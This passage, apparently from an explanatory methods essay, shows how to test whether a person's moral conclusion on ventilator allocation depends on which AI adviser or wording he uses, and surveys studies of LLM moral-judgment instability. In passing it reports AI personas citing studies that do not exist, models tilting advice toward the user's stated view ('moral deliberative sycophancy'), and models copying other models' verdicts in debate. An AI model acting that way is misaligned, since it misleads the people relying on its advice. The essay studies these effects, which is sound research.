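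This may seem to conflict with the commission's most famous document, the Belmont Report, which names three basic principles: respect for persons, beneficence (benefiting people and limiting harm) and justice. An account from the National Academies says the commission's recommendations rested on these principles. But in *Albert Jonsen*, an interview that the US health department recorded in 2004, Jonsen remembers that the commission had to start on its recommendations about fetal research immediately, and that it held its retreat on the principles about halfway through its four years.

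The members' agreement on the principles may also have been shallow. Tom Beauchamp, the philosopher who drafted the Belmont Report, told HHS that when he asked the staff director what the three principles meant, the director said he was not sure, and was not sure that the commission was either. Toulmin also told HHS that the members were too easily satisfied with stating the principles and did not think enough about how to balance them in particular situations. Both men were speaking decades later, and Jonsen and Toulmin had an interest in showing that people can reason well without principles. Beauchamp had no such interest, since he went on to co-write a leading textbook of medical ethics organised around principles, and his account also suggests that the agreement was shallow.

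If the committee member writes down his reasons only after finishing all his runs, he may similarly credit every verdict to one tidy principle that he settled on late. He should write down his reasons at the end of each run. His principles also need to be specific. Jonsen remarked that "research should be just" means little until someone explains what "just" covers, and the commission limited it to how researchers select their subjects. "The policy should be fair" is equally vague as a reason for drawing lots.

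In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) argues that agreement without shared principles, which he calls *incompletely theorized agreement*, is common and often valuable. For example, people may all want to protect endangered species, though some think humans have duties to nature, some want stable ecosystems and others hope for new medicines. They agree on the policy, and perhaps on a modest reason for it, without settling the deeper theory. The reverse also happens, as when people who all believe in racial equality disagree about affirmative action.

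Sunstein also describes the seven-member commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for US federal courts. Some people urged it to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime, but no evidence showed how much crime small differences in punishment prevented. The commission gave up on both theories and based the guidelines mainly on the average of past sentences. Sunstein thinks that agreeing on an outcome without agreeing on a theory lets people who disagree deeply live together and respect each other, and that someone can know a thing is wrong without knowing exactly why. He also warns that such agreements can be bad, since the past sentences might have reflected ignorance or prejudice.

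Sunstein's account suggests that the committee member can state his reasons without first deciding whether he is a utilitarian. "Nobody should lose their chance because of their age" is specific enough to compare across runs. But Sunstein was writing mainly about judges, who have many cases to decide and colleagues to get along with. A person examining their own conclusion has fewer excuses for stopping at specific reasons, and Sunstein accepts that moving to more general principles can expose bias and inconsistency. If the committee member gives that reason about age in one run and favours younger patients in another, he has an apparent inconsistency to examine.

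In a real experiment on almost the same question, AI systems agreed on the verdict but not on the reasons. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes ADEPT, a system in which six AI personas debate a policy and then vote. In two debates about a shortage of ventilators, the personas chose between four policies. A utilitarian, an intensive-care nurse, a disability-rights advocate and a virtue ethicist took part in both. In the second debate, a Kantian and a lawyer replaced the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist from the first.

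Both panels voted 4 to 2 for the same policy, which ranked patients by their chances of survival and broke ties with a lottery slightly weighted toward deprived areas and health workers. Comparing only these results would hide the effect of changing the panel, because three of the four personas that took part in both debates changed their votes. The nurse and the utilitarian had preferred to reassess patients every 48 hours and reallocate ventilators from those who were doing badly. They switched to the lottery policy in the second debate, where the lawyer argued that withdrawing ventilators could be illegal. The virtue ethicist switched from the lottery policy to one that never withdrew a ventilator for someone else's benefit.

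The article reports only one debate with each panel, so some of the switches could be run-to-run variation. The personas also sometimes cited studies that don't exist, which makes their reasons less reliable than their votes. A person's reasons are hard to compare because he rarely words the same thought the same way in two runs. The tree helps because the committee member can mark which option he took at each choice in each run, and add a branch for any consideration the tree lacks. For example, one of the two runs that ended at 2 did so because every patient deserves an equal chance, and the other because of what ranking patients would teach the public about disabled people. The first reason is already on the tree and the second needs a new branch, so the marks will differ even though the verdict is the same.

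## How much one adviser's moral advice changes with wording

Suppose the committee member puts his ventilator question to two AI advisers. One recommends drawing lots, and the other recommends choosing the patients likely to live longest. He can't yet attribute the difference to the change of adviser, because the first might have changed its recommendation if he had asked again or listed the policies in the other order. He needs to know how much one adviser's answers vary before he compares two advisers. This part of the test takes little effort, since he can send the same question many times without deliberating himself.

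A chatbot's replies vary because the model picks each word partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls the amount of randomness, but replies can differ a little even when it is zero. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), two runs of an AI agent on identical simulated data reached different conclusions 12% to 20% of the time, depending on the model. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an AI system graded the same material twice under the same conditions. The overall score moved by only about a point, but 21.2% of the individual results changed. A steady average over many questions would not reassure the committee member, who has only one question.

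Research on AI moral judgment often lacks a baseline for how consistent a model's answers are. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 studies and found that 45 examined how a case's wording or presentation affects the answer. Only 28 checked whether answers were consistent across similar cases or repeated queries, so at least 17 considered wording without checking consistency.

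The changes that researchers have tried run roughly from slight to large, though the effects do not always follow that order:

| Kind of change | What it would look like for the ventilator question |
|---|---|
| Resampling | Ask the identical question in a new conversation |
| Paraphrase | Replace "will die within days without one" with "cannot live more than a few days without one" |
| Option labels and order | Call the policies A and B instead of 1 and 2, or mention the lottery first |
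| Point of view | Write "a committee member must recommend" instead of "I must recommend" |
| Answer format | Ask for open advice instead of a choice, or ask whether drawing lots would be wrong |
| Conversation length | Give the argument for each policy in a separate message |
| The user's opinion | Add "I think we should draw lots" |

### Narration and instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. An AI model rewrote each post in 11 ways. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all since superseded) then decided who was at fault, giving 129,156 judgments in total. Each of the four also judged every original post three times. GPT-4.1 did not give the same verdict all three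 times on 3.9% of posts, compared with 13.4% for DeepSeek and an average of 8.3% across the four models.

Small edits, such as changing the time of day, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that these edits changed verdicts no more than chance would, since verdicts on unchanged text varied 8.3% of the time. But the 8.3% counts any disagreement among three runs, while the 7.5% compares one run with the model's usual verdict. By a rough calculation, one unchanged run would differ from the usual verdict 3% to 6% of the time, so the small edits may have had some effect.

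Changing the narration had a much larger effect than the small edits, flipping 24.3% of verdicts. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict held under the small edits but flipped when the narration changed. Retelling the story in the third person, with the narrator as "the main person", flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The other rewrite kept the posts' first person but removed the forum's slang, so that "Am I the asshole?" became "Am I at fault?", and it flipped 21.3%. The verdicts may therefore have depended partly on the forum's style rather than on who was telling the story.

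The instructions affected the verdicts about as much as the narration did. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where an operator puts a model's standing instructions, changed 22.5%. When the models received only the story, with no instructions, 55% of the verdicts differed. In these free replies, the models tended to offer support and practical advice, and they blamed the narrator 9.2% of the time, compared with 38.2% under the usual instructions. Some of the 55% may come from the difficulty of sorting free replies into categories, since two people sorting the same replies agreed on only 66% of them. They agreed on 89% when judging only whether the reply blamed the narrator.

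People who consult a chatbot usually just tell it their story, so the free replies are probably the closest to ordinary advice. An adviser that gives the committee member a firm verdict when he demands one may answer much less firmly when he talks to it without asking for a verdict.

There is some evidence that newer models are steadier. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, most of which also have successors now. Each model gave the same verdict on both wordings of a scenario in at least nine of ten paraphrased pairs. Ten pairs are too few to estimate a rate, and paraphrase is one of the milder changes, so this result doesn't conflict with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's. When a model was asked the same question three times, its verdict varied in at most 7 of 100 scenarios. The ethical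 theory it named as the basis for its verdict varied more, in 4 to 22 scenarios depending on the model. If the committee member records only verdicts, he may miss this kind of variation.

### Labels, order and negation

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave models dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which group of people to spare. When they relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B changed 53% of its answers, Mistral 7B 38%, Llama 3 8B 36% and Llama 3.1 70B 20%. These models are old and mostly small, and some of their answers would have changed even with the same labels, because the settings allowed some randomness.

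Oh and Demberg also showed that a model's habit of favoring one label can look like a moral value. In an earlier study's dilemmas, the first option spared older people over younger ones about three times as often as the second did, so a model that usually picked "Case 1" would seem to value the old above the young. After Oh and Demberg balanced the options, some models showed no clear preference on several traits.

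Yes/no questions have a similar problem. An adviser that favours drawing lots should answer yes to "Do you approve of drawing lots?" and no to "Do you oppose drawing lots?" Suppose that, over many runs, 40% of its answers to the first question favour lots, and 90% of its answers to the second do. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates the two influences as follows:

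- The difference, 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, measures the pull of the answer format. Here the adviser leans toward "no" whatever the question.
- The sum minus one, 0.4 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.3, estimates its underlying view on a scale from −1 (always against lots) to 1 (always for them).

A model's answer to a moral question can be pulled by the words "yes" and "no", by the order of the options, or by a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes. Huang varied these separately in 1.35 million queries, covering 20 dilemmas and ten models in 23 configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning off, had a total pull of −0.91, with −0.70 toward the word "no" and −0.21 toward the option listed last. GPT-5.6 Luna had a total pull of −0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it leaned toward affirming by 0.42, so reversing the question would not have exposed its bias. Every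 configuration showed at least one such pull. The newest Claude models in the study, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, already have successors, but Huang found no steady improvement from older models to newer ones.

Huang addresses this by letting the model state its decision in its own words and having a separate model record which option it chose. Two recording models agreed on 99.3% of the replies. The free replies in Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study were harder to classify, probably because nobody had asked for a decision. The committee member should therefore ask the adviser for a decision but let it choose the wording.

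Forcing a choice can also exaggerate instability. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models to agree or disagree with proposals about 14 dilemmas, 30 times for each wording. In one dilemma, a repairman considers robbing a store to pay for surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability. They gave the models either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", and counted agreeing with the first or disagreeing with the second as support for the robbery.

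Across all the dilemmas, support for the action among four small open models rose from 24% under "should" to 77% under "should not". It rose from 25% to 34% among American commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and fell from 37% to 21% among Chinese ones, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2. Newer versions have since replaced the leading models in both commercial groups. When people read a sample of 198 replies, they found that 39 of the 102 counted as support did not support the action, often because the model's reasoning opposed it. By the readers' judgment, support across all the models was 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not". Much of the small models' apparent reversal therefore came from mishandling the word "not". Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the sensitivity to wording, because it makes a model repeat its answer to the same version of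 a question without making its answers to different versions agree.

### Longer conversations and the user's opinion

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, none of which is now its company's most advanced model. A scripted user described a dilemma, gave one argument for acting and one against, then asked what to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored every reply, including its own, from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do).

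Swapping the order of the two arguments reversed the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Putting both arguments in one message instead of two reversed it in 10% to 24%. Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation only once, so some of these reversals could be run-to-run variation. Chance cannot explain all of them, because every model gave more weight to the later argument, and chance would not favour one direction. The extra weight on the later argument was statistically significant only when the arguments came in separate messages. The committee member could keep both arguments in one message or alternate their order across his repeats.

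In some conversations the user said early on whether they thought they should act. GPT-5.4 Pro and the Gemini models shifted toward the user's view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale, though individual cases moved by as much as 1.5 points. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift. More of the replies also contained reasoning that seemed designed to justify what the user already wanted to do, which Tennant and colleagues call *moral deliberative sycophancy*. The committee member, who wrote down his view before taking advice, should either leave it out of the conversation or state it identically in every run.

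### Framing or facts

A conclusion should change when the morally relevant facts change, so a rerun tests framing only if those facts stay the same. One way to check is to ask whether somebody could sensibly cite the difference between two versions as a reason for a different verdict. A switch to the third person would not be such a reason, but an added admission that the narrator has done this before would be. Six of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's 11 rewrites of each post added a remark of this kind, about the narrator's conduct or what others thought of it. These rewrites flipped 10.8% of verdicts, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that a model might be right to respond to the new information.

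A change in wording is not always easy to tell from a change in the facts. One of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's small edits deleted the narrator's height and weight from a post about body image, where those details could well matter. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and judged that all preserved the central conflict, but the researchers acknowledge that even a change in point of view can alter how deliberate an act seems. The committee member could ask two colleagues to each list the facts in one version without seeing the other, then compare the lists.

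Comparing two lists will show the daughter a difference, but whether it is morally relevant can depend on the moral theory. If she replaces "my father" with "an elderly man", someone who believes that children owe their parents special care will think she has changed the facts, while a utilitarian who counts everyone's interests equally may think she has changed only the wording. She has to decide whether the difference is relevant before she sees the results, and report her decision with them.

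Adding an option usually changes the facts, because it changes what the person can do. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, gave people and 15 AI models 307 dilemmas with two options, and then added a compromise and an option that recast the problem. People chose one of the additions about 60% of the time. The models did so 41% of the time when people had written the additions and 82% when GPT-5 had, although the two sets covered different dilemmas. If one adviser suggests a compromise and another does not, the committee member may be choosing from a different set of policies with each, so he should not record a change in his conclusion as just an effect of wording.

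An adviser can also be too stable. Tennant and colleagues found that chat about the weather left all four models' advice unchanged, as it should, while relevant new considerations changed it by up to 0.66 points. Claude Opus 4.6 responded least, and in dilemmas about how an AI agent should act, new reasons for acting changed its advice by only 0.15 points on average. Its resistance to the user's opinion may therefore partly reflect a general tendency not to change its advice.

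### How people compare

People's moral judgments also depend on presentation. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order of moral scenarios shifted professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, and affected which general principles the philosophers then endorsed. But AI models seem to be less consistent than people on paired yes/no questions. Huang cites a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder in which models contradicted themselves far more than human framing effects would predict.

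So the committee member's own conclusions could still vary even if the adviser's answers never did, and repeatedly querying the adviser without him measures only part of the variation in his runs. Those queries also may not show what the adviser would tell him in conversation. In Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, ChatGPT advised people to give much less than the amount it chose when asked directly.

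### Estimating run-to-run variation

The committee member can measure the adviser's part in this way:

1. Start a new conversation for each run, with the chatbot's memory off and the same model and settings. Write down the version and the date, because a company can change a model without changing its name.
2. Send the exact question and ask for a decision with reasons, in the adviser's own words. A colleague who does not know which wording produced a reply then scores it on the 0-to-10 scale.
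3. Do this ten times and calculate the standard deviation of the scores, *s*, which measures how widely they spread around their average.
4. Use *s* to decide how many repeats each version needs.
5. Write several rewordings, including one with the policies in reverse order and one that asks which policy is less fair. Check them against the list of facts, then run each one as often as the original, alternating between versions.
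6. Add one version with a relevant fact changed, such as "doctors can only guess how long each patient would live", to see whether the adviser responds.

For step 4, suppose he compares two wordings with *n* runs each. The 95% margin of error on the difference between their average scores is about 1.96 × *s* × √(2/*n*). He has decided that 2 points is the smallest difference that matters, so he might want a margin of no more than 1 point, which requires *n* of at least 7.7 × *s*². That means 8 runs of each wording if *s* is 1, 18 if it is 1.5, and 31 if it is 2.

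These numbers fit what researchers have found in other tasks. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that when AI systems grade answers, further repeats help less after about 20. In *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026), a model rated one image 5,000 times, and the average rating gained little stability beyond about 50 runs. Neither study concerned moral advice, so the committee member should rely on his own value of *s* where it suggests a different number.

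Someone typing questions by hand may manage only a few repeats, which can support only a weak claim. If five runs all favour the lottery, the adviser could still favour the other policy as much as 45% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 20 unanimous runs, that figure falls to 14%. The tester should also record how many runs favoured each policy, because an average can hide a split. Ten scores of 2 and ten of 8 average 5, the score for equally fair policies, even though the adviser never gave that score.

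## Choosing advisers that differ

Once the committee member knows how much one adviser's answers vary, he can start changing the adviser. A new brand may not change much. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, point out that Perplexity's chatbot combines the company's own model with web search and access to outside models, so someone who switches to it may be consulting the same model as before. His options differ in how much of the adviser they replace:

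| The other adviser | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The same adviser in a new conversation | The random element in its replies | Everything else |
| The same model with another persona | The outlook and tone that the instructions ask for | Whatever the model learned in training |
| Another model from the same developer | Size, version and some of the training | Usually the developer's rules for its models, and much of the training text |
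| A model from another developer | The rules, and the later stages of training that shape how a model gives advice | Probably much of the public text it learned from |
| A model adapted to another culture, or a conversation in another language | Which customs and examples come up most easily | Sometimes the underlying model |
| A human adviser | Training, experience and personal knowledge of the user | Shared culture, and the chatbot if the human consults one too |

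### How often models from different developers agree

Most people who want a second opinion from an AI system will try another company's. Studies disagree about how much difference this makes.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) found the highest agreement between models. The study gave 500 short moral questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, and had three people answer each one. On questions about whether an excuse for not doing something was reasonable, pairs of models gave the same verdict 91% of the time on average, compared with 88% for pairs of people.

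Neuman and colleagues also found agreement when they put five classic problems to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4. All eight said that a man could justifiably steal an overpriced drug to save his wife's life. Seven would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and the eighth declined to choose.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, found low agreement between seven older models, although each was fairly consistent with itself. The models judged 10,826 posts from a Reddit forum, and for each post they could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. In one post, the narrator had refused to buy emergency contraception for her socially anxious sister. Two models blamed the narrator, two blamed the sister, two blamed neither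 and one blamed both.

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) reports similarity scores of 24% to 48%, which measure how often two models were grouped together rather than how often they agreed. Seror asked 39 models five questions, such as whether it is acceptable to hide the truth to spare someone's feelings. Each model answered 161 times, choosing each time from a different list of 100 possible sets of answers. The lists forced trade-offs, so the choices revealed what a model would give up to get closer to the answers it favoured. Seven models chose more consistently than 95% of simulated random choosers. Seror mixed samples of those seven models' choices 500 times, and each time sorted the models into groups whose combined choices a single set of preferences could explain.

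The score is hard to interpret without knowing how often two samples from the same model would agree. By a simpler measure, the seven models looked much alike, since the answers they seemed to favour most all lay between 2.2 and 3.06 on a scale from 0 to 5.

Most of the remaining conflict probably comes from differences in the questions. Machidon and colleagues selected short, clear questions with two possible verdicts, while the Reddit posts were long, messy stories with five possible verdicts. The same models can agree on one question and disagree on another. When Neuman and colleagues asked whom to leave behind if a lifeboat could hold only eight of nine people, four models chose an artist, three a grandmother and one a sailor. Only 9 of the 28 pairs of models agreed, compared with all 28 on the stolen drug question. This fits with a study of 1,618 real dilemmas by Russo, Nozza and colleagues,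 *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, which found that models reproduced human judgments only where people largely agreed with one another.

Somewhat newer models still disagree on contested cases. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash the 1,000 Reddit posts on which commenters disagreed most. Before the models saw each other's answers, pairs of them agreed on 53% to 66% of the posts. These figures may overstate how similarly the models judge, because some agreement would occur by chance. When GPT-4.1 and Claude judged the same posts, GPT-4.1 sided with the narrator 79% of the time and Claude 56%. Two models giving verdicts at random in those proportions would both side with the narrator on about 44% of posts.

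Some of this disagreement may not come from the change of model. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports that spelling out the consequences in the prompt left a model's decision unchanged on 73% to 97% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Two advisers that agree 80% of the time might therefore differ no more than a single adviser does after a modest change to its prompt.

The developer seems to matter most where its rules are unclear. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compares how twelve leading models responded to more than 300,000 scenarios that set one value against another. Models from different families had systematically different priorities. Models broke the written rules for their behaviour 5 to 13 times as often in the scenarios where they disagreed most, and the researchers traced some of the inconsistency to rules that were ambiguous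 or contradicted one another.

### Habits that models share

Models may also agree because they share a tendency. Harvard's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* describes a test of GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Claude on choices between two values that people consider sacred, such as worker safety and protecting the environment. The models rated these choices very difficult but made the same choice in almost every trial, always favouring human safety. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) likewise reports that models consistently put safety above human autonomy and transparency. If every adviser the committee member tries gives special weight to preventing deaths, switching between them will not show him how much that weighting affected his conclusion.

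Advisers can share a tendency in their advice even when they interpret the problem differently. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) compared four smaller models from four developers with the top-voted human advice on 11,565 posts about relationships. All four models put a post in the same category, out of 70 kinds of problem, only 17.8% of the time. Yet all four were reluctant to recommend leaving a partner. On posts where at least 70% of the human comments discussed leaving, the models recommended it about half as often as people did. Many of these posts involved abuse or threats to safety. Forum users upvote blunt advice, so friends or relatives would probably be less emphatic than the commenters. But comparing the models only with one another would not have revealed their reluctance.

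### Changing less than the developer

The easiest way to vary an adviser is to change its persona, and this can be enough to influence people. Lyu and colleagues built deontological and utilitarian advisers on the same model, and these left people with different moral inclinations. But new instructions don't change everything about a model. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorted models' moral explanations by the stage of moral development they resembled, and found very little variation across prompts or model sizes.

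Personas also make the result hard to interpret. Suppose the committee member tells an adviser to reason as a strict utilitarian and then decides to save the patients likely to live longest. This shows that a determined advocate can persuade him, but not whether his usual adviser had persuaded him.

A different model from the same developer may also be less capable. Machidon and colleagues tested two sizes of Google's Gemma on questions about which of two options would leave people better off. The larger matched the human majority on 88% of the questions and the smaller on 51%, about what guessing would achieve, so disagreement with the smaller model would reveal little about the moral question.

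They also tested GaMS, which other developers built from Gemma for use in Slovene. On questions about duties and excuses, the larger GaMS matched the human majority 74% of the time, compared with 89% for the Gemma model of the same size. So adapting a model can change its judgments, although all the questions were in English and the result isn't evidence about Slovene moral views. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, reports that models' moral judgments match those of people much better in some languages than in others. A bilingual committee member could ask in both languages, but would have to check that the translation kept the facts the same.

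### Why advisers should not see each other's answers

Letting the advisers discuss their disagreements makes their agreement hard to interpret, because whether they agree can depend heavily on who answers first. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debate experiment, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on 66% of the posts when they answered separately. When Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 could read its verdict, they agreed immediately on nearly 90%. When GPT-4.1 went first, they agreed immediately on only about 40%.

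The researchers estimated how strongly each model followed verdicts it had just seen. Seeing one earlier verdict in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of giving that verdict by 9.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 5.2, and Claude's by 1.03, which is almost no effect. DeepSeek-V3.2 was less likely to give a verdict after seeing it. The researchers had instructed the models not to change their verdicts merely to reach consensus.

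GPT-4.1 was more independent than Claude in a version where the models answered at the same time and then read each other's reasons. Claude changed its verdict in 28% of their debates, and GPT-4.1 in only 3%. Instructions to value consensus as much as correctness made all three models change more often, but GPT-4.1 remained the least flexible. The researchers ran each debate once, so the outcome for any single post is uncertain, though the differences across 1,000 posts are too large to be chance.

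Discussion can also shift a group toward a view that its members did not hold separately. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral norm for the greater good. Each model answered alone and after six rounds of discussion with one or two copies of itself. When the dilemma involved direct harm, such as pushing one person to save five, every model rated the act as more acceptable after discussion, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. With all models pooled, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as large in a group. Ratings of less direct harm, such as flipping a switch, did not change significantly.

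The members of each group were copies of one model, so the shift must have come from the discussion. Groups of people shift in the same direction, which one earlier study attributed to people giving more weight to consequences. The models seemed instead either to give less weight to norms or to become more impartial between strangers and people they knew. A panel of advisers might therefore be more willing than any of its members alone to approve taking a ventilator from one patient to save two others.

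The committee member should therefore not paste one adviser's reply into another's chat or mention what it recommended. Products that combine several models' answers into one are unsuitable unless they also show what each model said before it was given the others' answers. He can have the advisers debate after he has recorded their separate answers, and count the debate as another run.

### Human advisers

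A person is likely to give different reasons from a model even when they reach the same verdict. When the people and models in Machidon and colleagues' study judged an act to be wrong, they chose their reasons from a list of ten principles, including harm, honesty and keeping promises. The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of reasons by dividing the number of principles that both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. The average overlap was 0.69 between two of the leading models, 0.42 between two people, and 0.35 between a person and a model. The people were ticking boxes, not giving advice, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. Still, the results suggest that adding a person would widen the range of reasons more than adding another company's model. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found a similar gap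 on a task unrelated to morality.

Hospitals employ ethics consultants to advise on cases like the ventilator shortage, and these consultants rely on widely varying sources. Turner, Brummett and Salter (2025), in *On What Grounds?*, asked 95 consultants and teachers of clinical ethics which references they used. The respondents named 451 references, of which 315 were unique, including articles, books, laws, hospital policies and religious teachings. Their lists overlapped very little, even on the same topic. Turner and colleagues used a convenience sample, and they don't know whether the variation reflects real disagreement about what to recommend, since two consultants could cite different articles and give the same advice.

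Ethics consultants also differ on whether they should recommend anything. Schmitz, Groß and Pauli (2021), in *Is there a need for a clear advice?*, studied more than ten years of consultations at a German university hospital where the ethics service treats recommendations as optional. Only some of the consultations produced a recommendation. AI advisers vary in the same way. In Neuman and colleagues' study, Mistral Medium 3.1 declined to choose in the trolley problem even when pressed, while the other seven models chose. The committee member should record a refusal as a difference between advisers, because an adviser that only asks questions may lead him to a different conclusion from one that takes a side.

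A hospital worker who asks a colleague for advice may not get an independent view. The colleague may already know the worker's opinion and want to stay on good terms, or may have asked a chatbot before they spoke. The worker can ask whether the colleague used a chatbot, and can also choose an adviser outside the hospital.

### Picking a set

The committee member could use four advisers: the one he would normally consult, a leading model from another developer, a model he expects to disagree, and a person. To find a model likely to disagree, he can send several candidates a related question, such as whether a hospital should allocate donated organs by lottery. He should ask each candidate about ten times and choose one whose answers are steady but differ from his usual adviser's in verdict or reasons. Steadiness matters because an adviser that answers almost at random will disagree with anyone,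 and 30 of Seror's 39 models failed his consistency test even at its most lenient threshold. He should not screen the candidates on the ventilator question itself, because he would be selecting for the result he is about to measure.

Choosing advisers that differ makes the test better for finding out whether the choice of adviser could change a person's conclusion, but worse for estimating how often people would reach different conclusions with the advisers they really use. A public body that wants that estimate should sample the most popular chatbots in proportion to their use.

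As with individual runs, he can reject an adviser for getting the facts wrong or ignoring one of the policies, but not for its values. If he rejected a Catholic bioethicist for starting from the wrong principles, he would be removing the kind of difference he was looking for. He should choose all the advisers before the first run and report any he drops.

Even a well-chosen set of advisers has weaknesses. Different developers train on overlapping text, so their models may share errors that none of the comparisons reveal. Turner and colleagues' consultants had little in common, so one colleague cannot represent human advisers in general. Agreement between last year's models is a poor guide to agreement between this year's, and every model named in these studies of agreement is at least one version behind its developer's latest. Companies also withdraw old models, so he should save the full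 conversations in case he can't consult the same set again.

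## Running the deliberation again with people

The committee member can start a new conversation with an adviser for every run, but he will remember the earlier runs. By the time he talks to his second adviser, he has heard the first one's arguments and may not want to contradict the verdict he wrote down.

Researchers can try to get around this by having each person consult several advisers in a random order, giving different advisers to different people, bringing a group back together without telling its members that they have met before, or simulating the people.

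### The same person with several advisers

If everyone talks to adviser A first and adviser B second, their second conclusion might differ from their first because they are tired or have thought about the question for longer. In a *crossover design*, half the people talk to A first and the other half talk to B first. This cancels out the effects of time but not the first adviser's influence on the second conversation.

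Suppose everyone starts at 5 on the committee member's scale. Adviser A raises a score by 2 points, adviser B lowers it by 2, and half of the first adviser's effect remains when the person talks to the second.

| Order | Score after the first conversation | Score after the second conversation |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 + 1 − 2 = 4 |
| B, then A | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 1 + 2 = 6 |

In a crossover, each person talks to both advisers, half of them in each order. If the advisers' effects differ by 4 points and half of the first adviser's effect remains when people talk to the second, the crossover will measure an average difference of only 3 points. If a share *c* remains, it will measure 1 − *c*/2 of the true difference. Two weeks after people talked to the deontological and utilitarian advisers built by Lyu and colleagues, 59% and 74% of the gaps between the groups remained. At those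 rates, a crossover with a two-week break would measure only 63% to 71% of the true difference. A longer break might help, though Teng and colleagues saw no fading after two weeks.

Carry-over therefore tends to make conclusions look less dependent on the adviser than they are. It can also have the opposite effect, because an argument for lotteries may seem more striking to someone who has just heard the case against them. Researchers can measure run-to-run variation by adding groups who talk to the same adviser twice.

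A crossover needs fewer people than a design with separate groups, because each person serves as their own comparison. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people the replies of three AI advisers to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or spend more time with one's children. They estimated from a pilot study that they needed 75 to 100 people to detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. If one person's two scores correlate at 0.5, two separate groups would need about 175 people each to detect the same difference.

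Park and colleagues measured which adviser people would rather ask, so their study can't show how often a second adviser changes someone's mind. But it does show why researchers should not simply compare the users of different chatbots. One adviser argued from a person's values for the decision those values favoured, one argued for the same decision for other reasons, and one argued from the person's values for the opposite decision. People most often preferred the third (40% of choices). If people choose their advisers partly by their values, the users of two chatbots may have disagreed before they consulted them.

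As one person, the committee member can't average over different orders of advisers. He can still toss a coin to decide which adviser to consult first, and reread his original view before the second conversation. He learns more if his verdict changes than if it stays the same, because carry-over from the first conversation would usually keep it from changing.

### Different people with different advisers

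Carry-over disappears if each person talks to only one adviser. Researchers assign people to advisers at random and compare the groups' final verdicts. They can also first pair people who start with the same verdict, then give each member a different adviser.

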